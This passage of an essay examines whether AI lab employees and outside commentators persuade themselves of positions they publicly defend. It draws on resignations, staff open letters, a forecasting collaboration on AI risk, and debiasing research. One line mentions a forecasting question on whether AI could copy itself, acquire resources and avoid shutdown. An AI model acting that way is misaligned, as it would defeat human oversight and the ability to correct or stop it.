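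He was describing preference falsification, in this case by people who appear calm in public but are afraid in private. If he is right, some sceptics are wrong to suspect that companies are inventing the danger to make their products seem powerful. But he named nobody, and a private remark isn't necessarily more honest than a public one. An executive talking to a worried young researcher may also be adjusting the message to suit the listener.

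Two current colleagues publicly backed the Anthropic researcher who resigned. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The other, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

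According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Zvi Mowshowitz called these replies a preference cascade, the kind of chain reaction Kuran described. The label fits only partly, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed a public statement about the pace of AI development in July, so they hadn't been hiding their concern. Speaking candidly probably wasn't very risky either. Within a week, paddo notes, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Hubinger's estimate and his admission that there was no plan were more specific than the July statement, and Coxon's resignation gave him an occasion to publish them.

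Marks's remark counts somewhat against the idea that defending a lab makes people complacent about AI. If that idea were right, the most senior staff should be the least worried, since they have presumably defended their lab the longest. But the remark is only his impression, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to join early and rise to senior positions.

Lab staff have to defend their company's decision to build AI, not their fear of it. An employee could persuade herself that the decision is right even if her estimate of the danger stayed the same or rose, because the more dangerous AI seems, the more it matters who builds it. Coxon described this reasoning at Anthropic, where he said people "believe no one else will act responsibly". Hubinger's 10% is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't talked him out of his fear, but weak evidence of how he came to think that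 working there is the right response.

Coxon describes changing his mind more than revealing a belief he had kept secret. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts earnest. He then came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. But he had only four months at Anthropic to observe his colleagues. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors but was worried about what pressure to race would do later.

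### Zarkesh's letter

Of the former employees' accounts, Shaya Zarkesh's comes closest to describing a belief that shifted. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, researched training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that even while he was questioning the company's impact, he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he left.

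He traces the bias to Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier, which is largely that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more charitably its staff judge OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend their own speed, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. He adds that people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and that a bias is hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it.

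Coxon had made a similar observation in September, when he told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Zarkesh may well have read this before he wrote, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. They suggest that the bias, if it exists, should be larger in judgements about rivals' intentions than in estimates of how dangerous AI is.

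Zarkesh's explanation resembles cognitive dissonance, except that the cause is doing the work rather than arguing for it. Identity and like-minded colleagues would also affect an engineer who never gave an interview. So his letter is evidence that working at a lab can distort judgement, but much weaker evidence that speaking publicly for a lab can.

Zarkesh says he was surprised by how much his perspective shifted in the three months after he left. That fits a change of view better than hidden doubts, which he would already have had when he left. But he spent those months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. He may have learned that the rivals were better than he had thought, or he may have moved towards his new listeners' views, as speakers did in the audience-tuning experiments. He can't easily tell from memory whether his old opinion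 of OpenAI was biased or just poorly informed.

Both men's accounts are more useful as evidence of their colleagues' sincerity. Zarkesh is confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world" and credits the company with costly decisions, such as delaying its next large training run. Coxon called its safety work earnest. As critics, both could easily have called their former colleagues hypocrites, so their praise is stronger evidence than the company's own assurances.

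### Problems with the testimony of people who leave

Stories like Zarkesh's can only come from the narrow group of employees whose views shifted on the job but who never completely persuaded themselves that the company is right, because full believers have no reason to leave over it and people the job never influenced have no change of mind to report. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic at all. His letter therefore shows that such a bias can occur, but it can't be used to estimate how common the bias is.

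Former employees also become advocates. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), and he also gave interviews and spoke at a protest. He gave up his Anthropic shares two months before any would have vested, which suggests he meant what he said, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. But if advocacy changes people's beliefs, it should change his too.

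Former staff may also misremember how they felt. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, recalls a "fear-greed complex that paralyzed me" there (Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*). He may be right, but he wrote this after fleeing the San Francisco Bay Area because he thought everyone there had the same complex, and his mood at the time of writing could easily have affected his memory. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, spoke of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", as Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported. People can resist such pressure, give in to it outwardly, or come to agree with it.

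A dated record of earlier beliefs would help show whether former staff changed their minds, but they rarely have one. Coxon has a partial record. The July statement he signed didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and six weeks later he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. This doesn't establish that he changed his mind, since people often sign statements milder than their own views.

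### Open letters by serving staff

Current employees have also dissented together, in two letters from 2026 that the table compares. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gives the counts for "We Will Not Be Divided". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories made on the day of publication, gives those for "Pacing the Frontier".

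| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Request | Google and OpenAI should keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight | The US government should support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier AI development |
| Signatures | Over 450 | 1,134 |
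| Anonymous | About half | 24% |
| Largest group | Google, almost 400 | Anthropic, 533 |

The July statement had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and more than 1,300 by September. These signatures show that some lab staff have neither stayed silent nor been won over to their employer's position. They are weaker evidence about doubts over particular releases, because both letters stayed fairly close to what the employers were saying. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July statement. Around the time of the February letter, OpenAI's chief executive told his staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

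The share of signatories who stayed anonymous is a crude measure of how risky staff think it is to speak openly. It was about twice as high in February, when staff were opposing demands from the US government, as in July, when several of their bosses had signed. But most of the February signatories worked at Google, compared with about one in six in July, so the difference could also reflect how Google treats its critics.

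The views of those who didn't sign are even harder to infer. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so perhaps one in ten had signed on the first day. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or not got round to it.

Some signatories hoped to set off the process Kuran described. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs see that the others also want to slow down.

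Seventy people, only about 6% of the signatories, added public comments, and a few criticized their own side more sharply than the statement did. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. People who had all absorbed one company line would probably not disagree this openly, but this small group may be unusually outspoken.

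Others said that evidence had changed their views. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace still shocked him. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, had worked in AI for a decade and kept being surprised however often she updated her predictions. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had been writing his own code a year earlier, but was now giving the company's model high-level instructions and letting it run the experiments. All three cited events that outsiders can partly check, and this evidence led them to favour an option to slow down. Ordinary learning therefore explains their views more plausibly than self-persuasion in their employers' favour.

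Senior staff can express such worries and continue their work. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, as Nolan reported. Pachocki also argues that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI. He may have good reasons for that view, but it also gives his company a reason to continue, so self-persuasion would be easiest to miss there.

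Anthropic staff seem to disagree about whether the company has kept to its principles. Nolan's November report on its culture relies on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Five people can't represent a company of more than 5,000, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. Hiring alone, without any self-persuasion, could also explain what the five describe.

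### Surveys of lab employees

An anonymous survey could reach people who never resign, sign letters or talk to journalists. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has designed one with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. According to AIWI, the questions cover what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, where they can take concerns, and how companies evaluate them. AIWI promises a report, but the survey invitation includes no sample size, response rate or results.

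The survey's results will depend heavily on who responds. Suppose 20% of a lab's 1,000 employees have serious doubts. If 30% of the doubters respond but only 5% of the others do, the survey gets 60 doubters and 40 others, making it appear that 60% of staff have serious doubts. A survey run by a whistleblower organization may attract doubters, though the most worried employees could also be the most afraid of exposure. AIWI says in one place that it collects no metadata and in another that it monitors metadata to catch impostors, which might discourage cautious employees from responding.

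The questions about barriers could show how hard it is for staff to speak candidly, and so whether preference falsification is likely. They wouldn't detect self-persuasion, because someone who has lost her doubts is no longer hiding them. To detect it, researchers would have to ask staff for an estimate, such as the chance that the latest release causes serious harm, and how often they defend the company in public, then ask the same people again a year later. Full anonymity makes this difficult, but respondents could choose a private code that links their answers without identifying them.

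Surveys of the wider field don't show what lab staff believe in private. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, as Nolan notes. Hubinger's public estimate is higher than 5% and covers only a decade, so he, at least, doesn't seem to have become less worried than outsiders. But he leads a team that works on this danger and may have been more worried than most before he took the job.

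## Self-persuasion among outside advocates and sceptics

Some people outside the labs make a career of warning that AI could kill everyone, and others make a career of arguing that the danger is exaggerated. If defending a release can change a researcher's mind, years of public argument could change their minds too.

### How they differ from lab spokespeople

Outside advocates also speak under their own names, repeat the same case for years and risk their reputations if they change their minds. They often speak to people who agree with them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many people expected AI to reach human level soon and fewer thought it was practically useless.

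Outside advocates' and sceptics' income may depend more directly on their message than a lab researcher's does. If the director of a nonprofit lowers her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 3%, donors who gave because they were afraid may stop giving, and she may have to lay off her friends. A sceptic who sells a newsletter to readers tired of AI hype may lose subscribers by raising the same estimate. A lab researcher who privately turned against one release would still get her salary, though she usually has far more money at stake overall.

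Some of the theories imply that outside advocates are at greater risk of self-persuasion than lab staff, because advocates usually choose their own topic, think up their own arguments, and can't tell themselves that a manager made them do it. But advocates don't decide on releases, so their mistakes matter mainly through their influence on laws and public opinion.

Selection is also a stronger rival explanation for outsiders than for employees, since people who become full-time campaigners against something almost always fear it already. Outsiders are less likely to have formed their views from private evidence, because they rarely see unpublished test results.

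### Two months of argument between the camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work through their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

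The 11 sceptics had taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and two were experts. The researchers picked them for the quality of their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The researchers chose people they expected to put the risk above 10% and whom others had recommended as good at explaining that view. Many of the recommendations came from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

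Over eight weeks, the participants wrote out their reasoning on an online forum and had a video call with a member of the other camp every two weeks. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three extra sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

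| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, one moved some probability to outcomes in which AI takes over without causing such a catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Arguing with the sceptics may therefore have had very little effect. The project had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without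 meeting the other camp.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often abandon their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Commitment or different worldviews

Commitment could explain why the camps moved so little. The sceptics had already submitted low estimates in 2022, and the researchers then put everyone in a group defined by its position. That may have made them harder to persuade, as open endorsement did in Kiesler's experiments.

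However, the camps did not move apart over two months of writing out their reasons. If defending a view also made people more extreme, the effect on their estimates must have been small or masked by the news. Nobody measured their resistance to new evidence, so that could still have grown.

Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often been fatal for less intelligent ones when they arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

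The camps also agreed on a surprising amount. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned 40%, where very bad outcomes included extinction, huge population losses and widespread misery. They disagreed more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it by 2450.

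People who merely wanted to contradict the other team would probably not have agreed this closely. But the researchers had sorted them only by their estimates for 2100, so they were committed to those estimates and could agree on everything else without backing down.

Some of the disagreement may come from people defining terms differently. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates the two camps' arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The participant who moved probability from catastrophe to takeover was partly reclassifying bad futures, and may have been as worried as before.

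The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the camps closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Each camp would also learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because when a trusted peer changes their mind, it suggests that surprising evidence has turned up, but wanting to agree with one's friends could have the same effect.

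Commitment and worldview are hard to separate because a worldview may itself partly result from years of arguing. Separating them would require randomly assigning half of each camp to defend their estimates in public and the rest to study the same material privately.

### How political experts explained their misses

Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the collaboration, had earlier spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political and economic experts. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points between three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. They did barely better than they would have by giving each outcome a one-third chance, but much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

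The most accurate experts were those Tetlock called foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Those he called hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything. When an event surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds implied, and hedgehogs by 19%. If those odds implied a change from 20% to 50%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 38% and a typical hedgehog at about 26%.

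Hedgehogs excused their misses by saying that the event had nearly happened, that they had been right to err on the side of caution, or that the forecast hadn't had enough time to come true. Almost nobody excused a rival's miss by saying the rival had nearly been right. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, the hedgehogs still did worse. Many experts also remembered giving higher odds to what happened than they really had.

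Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock writes that the results favour those who suspect that more famous experts are less accurate. Self-persuasion could explain the overconfidence if giving interviews makes experts surer of themselves. But selection could also explain it. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that an expert who wants media attention shouldn't be diffident, so confident experts may simply get more invitations.

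Both AI camps could use the hedgehogs' excuses. If a predicted disaster doesn't arrive, someone worried about AI can say that it is late or that the warnings helped prevent it. If AI passes a test that a sceptic expected it to fail, the sceptic can say that the test never measured real intelligence. Either might be right, but a person who always has such a reply won't learn much from being wrong. Forecasts about 2100 make this worse, because forecasters will have to wait decades to find out whether they were right.

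### Who expected too little from AI

Forecasts about AI's abilities could be checked much sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

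Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but he made the same mistake. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected this to take until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

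Todd has a stake in this because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own errors with numbers and dates, which makes them easy to check. He attributes them mainly to not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and says he had corrected this by the end of 2025.

Some people who worry about AI predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of a rapid takeoff and found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace they had described. By July, with more data, they raised that estimate to about 75%.

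Company leaders have the strongest financial reason to promise fast progress, but their forecasts were the most accurate. They had also seen models that nobody else had. Bias can make someone's confidence less informative without making their conclusion false, and a listener who ignored these leaders because of their motives would have made worse forecasts.

According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had on average put a 9.7% chance on the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far was almost unrelated to how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so the results offer little support for the view that the sceptics are also wrong about the danger.

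The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in removing carbon dioxide from the air, and on that question they were less accurate. The median expert had predicted that 0.60 million tonnes would be removed in 2024 and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better forecasts about AI could therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress rather than insight into AI. In a separate survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

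### Changing sides and standing firm

One concerned participant in the 2023 collaboration lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 30% during the project. They said public opinion had shifted so much, with leading figures signing a statement about the danger, that a slowdown in AI research had become more likely. This was a large change for someone recruited to represent the worried side, though the published account uses an alias, which made the change easier to admit.

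Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, moved the other way. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. He had been struck by how capable language models had become and by how many copies of a model can share what each one learns. He had never campaigned against people who worried about AI, so he had less to take back than a professional sceptic would. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that Hinton had since admitted his predictions about AI replacing radiologists were wrong.

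Matthew Barnett, a researcher, argued that GPT-4's good grasp of human values should reassure people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades. Yudkowsky replied in October 2023 that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. If so, GPT-4's grasp of those values should not have surprised him. The two disagreed about what his older writings implied, and Tetlock's findings about experts are a reason not to settle such questions from memory.

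In October 2024, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was still dismissing the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He argued that language models lack lasting memory, can't really reason or plan, and understand the physical world less well than a cat does. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with his claim about reasoning, but they don't test his claim about the physical world. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, so he is also an example of lab staff defending a view that suited their employer.

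None of these cases isolates self-persuasion. The people who changed their minds pointed to outside events, and those who didn't gave reasons that could be right. Both camps also seem more stubborn in hindsight than they were, because people who switched sides, as Hinton did, are now counted with their new camp.

### Whether either camp deserves more trust

Self-persuasion gives little reason to trust one camp more than the other. Debaters on both sides leaned toward the position they were randomly assigned, and the theories give no reason to expect the effect to depend on whether a position is alarming or reassuring.

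Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. A campaigner would sound convinced of the danger with a probability of 90% if it were real and, because campaigning has made her surer, 80% if it weren't. Hearing her sound convinced should raise the listener's estimate only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

A biased sceptic might have a 90% chance of sounding convinced that a danger is exaggerated if it is, and an 80% chance if the danger is real. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should lower that to about 9% after hearing the sceptic sound convinced. The listener can learn more from the sceptic's arguments, which are just as good or bad whatever made the sceptic believe them.

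One camp could be more biased than the other. To justify discounting one side more, someone would have to measure self-persuasion in both, and nobody appears to have done so. The experiments also suggest the effect is too small to explain the disagreement. Debaters moved by a few percentage points, while the concerned group's final median was more than 150 times the sceptics'.

The same reasoning applies to people who accuse Anthropic of talking itself into believing it should lead the race. They may be right about the company's staff, but they have also repeated their own case for years, and neither point settles whether Anthropic's strategy makes AI safer.

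## Ways to limit belief change in people who speak for an organization

Warnings about bias have a poor record, although warning staff would be the easiest way for an AI lab to deal with self-persuasion. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, mention earlier research in which telling negotiators about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann's reminder to be neutral had no clear effect on his law students either. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe an experiment in which even a 100-euro prize for accuracy failed to reduce bias in students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers.

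Remedies have worked better when they gave people a specific task, usually looking for reasons they might be wrong. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies in an AI lab or another research organization.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied how people with existing opinions about capital punishment judged new evidence on it. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way removed their bias toward their existing opinions, while telling them to weigh the evidence fairly did not help. The technique also worked in a second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

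The people in the capital punishment experiment had chosen their own side, as most lab staff have. A researcher reading reassuring safety test results could ask herself whether she would find the method as convincing if the model had failed.

The technique can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that when experts listed arguments against a figure someone had given them, the figure had less influence on their own estimates. But the experts had no reason to defend that figure.

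### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and her colleagues tried a similar remedy on 98 MBA students, who were randomly assigned sides and negotiated in pairs over a $100,000 claim from a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close. Before guessing, half of the students read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and then listed the weaknesses of theirs. After the guesses, the pairs had half an hour to settle, and each student lost $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement.

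Plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than defendants' without the lists and $4,676 more with them. Nine of the 26 pairs without lists failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with lists. The experiment was small, so the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000.

According to Stark and Milyavsky, the original instructions also told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may have adjusted their guesses to correct for that gap. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they thought too suggestive and ran a modified version of the experiment with 468 students from 12 American law schools, who played the lawyers instead of the parties.

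| Plaintiff lawyers' average minus defence lawyers' average | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Opinion of a fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The lists seem to have removed the bias from the students' predictions, though that bias was small to begin with and the reduction could be due to chance. They had almost no effect on the students' views of what was fair. If the same is true in a lab, listing the weaknesses of a release might correct a researcher's estimate of the risk but not her opinion that the risk was worth taking.

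In Jeklic (2023), *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, 166 people played legal advisers, and the claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than the defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried warning the advisers about this bias, having them take the other side's perspective, and having them make a second estimate assuming their first was wrong. These measures reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

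The least encouraging result is that lawyers predicted the outcomes of their real cases no more accurately after giving reasons why they might fail. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers for their minimum goal in a case heading for trial and how likely they were to achieve it. Some of the lawyers, chosen at random, had to give reasons why they might fail before making their estimates. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and more experienced ones were no better calibrated. Those who were 86% to 100% sure reached their goal only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

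Goodman-Delahunty and her colleagues suggest that people who have invested more in a case may be harder to debias. Practising lawyers may also have already thought of the reasons they would list, in which case listing them would add little. A researcher who has worked on a model for a year is more like these lawyers than like an MBA student with a new case file, so a lab shouldn't expect too much from lists. But a list takes only ten minutes to write, and a speaker can keep hers private, as the MBA students did, so she has no reason to leave anything out.

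### Getting criticism before taking a position

Expecting to face a critic can make people think harder or become more defensive, depending on whether they have already taken a position. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their answers to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative, or unknown to them. Half wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half afterwards.

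Scorers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the person saw only one side, and a 3 meant they recognized at least two sides but did not connect them.

| Expected to justify their views to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
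| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected a critic whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Those who knew the critic's views moved towards them only if they wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who wrote first averaged about 5.5 when they expected a liberal, 4.4 when they expected a conservative, and 4.8 when they answered anonymously. Those who rated the policies first averaged about 4.7 whether they expected a liberal or a conservative. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that some people who move towards an audience's views return to their earlier views once the audience is gone.

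These differences are modest, and complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate. But other research also suggests that accountability can help or harm. A National Academies chapter cites studies in which accountability improved probability estimates and others in which it made people more defensive or more committed to lost investments. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

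Reviewers should ask a lab their hardest questions before it announces a release, and preferably before the staff involved have told anyone what they think. The same questions at a hostile hearing a month later might only make staff more defensive. The reviewers should also be people whose conclusions staff can't guess. At an internal meeting, everyone usually knows what the leadership wants, so staff may shift their views towards it.

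### Changing who speaks and who judges

A lab could also change people's jobs instead of trying to change how they think. The measures in the table are extrapolations from other settings.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People who defend releases don't assess their risks | Arguing for a side can shift a person's beliefs | The people who know most say less in public |
| Outside reviewers don't know which lab hired them | Forensic experts' scores leaned towards the side they thought had hired them | Well-known models are hard to disguise |
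| Staff take turns writing the case against a release | Debaters' political differences shrank after debates in which many had argued against their own politics | Staff time, and some may do it half-heartedly |
| Staff record private risk estimates before they start speaking | Political experts misremembered their own forecasts | Lawyers may not want such records to exist |

If a company has different people speak for it and assess its risks, the speakers may still persuade themselves, but this does less damage. Separating the roles doesn't make the assessors neutral, since they own shares in the company and hear their colleagues' arguments.

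Hiding the employer's identity comes closer to preventing the bias. Babcock and colleagues note that negotiators showed no bias when they read the file before learning their side, but that people in a real accident know their side from the start. Lab employees likewise know who employs them, so only outsiders could work without knowing the employer. Several labs could, for example, jointly fund a program that sends models to outside reviewers without naming the developer.

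If an organization has staff take turns writing the opposing case, it should assign the turns by lottery so that nobody looks disloyal or has to justify taking on the task. But one week of writing against a release may not offset a year of defending it.

Recording an estimate makes a later change of view visible, though it doesn't prevent one. Keeping the record private also seems fairly safe, since Tetlock's anonymous participants did not think in simpler terms after taking a position. Deutsch and Gerard's participants did stick to answers they had written down privately, but that might be an advantage here, because the aim is to protect a judgement that someone made before she began defending the company.

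Asking for an estimate in parts might help too. Spamann cites an experiment by Mark Schweizer in which the bias disappeared when people estimated each part of a calculation separately and then saw the result. Suppose a researcher thinks, before any tests, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. She expects the tests to miss the danger 30% of the time, and to clear 90% of safe models. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous should be

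(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

If she has been telling interviewers 2%, she would have to decide which of her numbers was wrong.

The most serious drawback of having spokespeople speak in place of researchers is that the public would hear less from the people who understand the models best. The experiments suggest a bias of perhaps 2 to 4 percentage points, and a spokesperson who has never run a safety test could easily mislead listeners by more than that. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could explain in public what the tests found, including the bad results, and executives could defend the decision.

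### How Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

One new employee, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, combined several of these ideas. He had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly working on AI risk. In November 2025, he explained publicly why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

He had already published his main views on AI, and he restated some of them when he joined. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Others can compare his later views with these statements, but a precise number would have been better, because his estimate could fall from 60% to 15% and still be in double digits.

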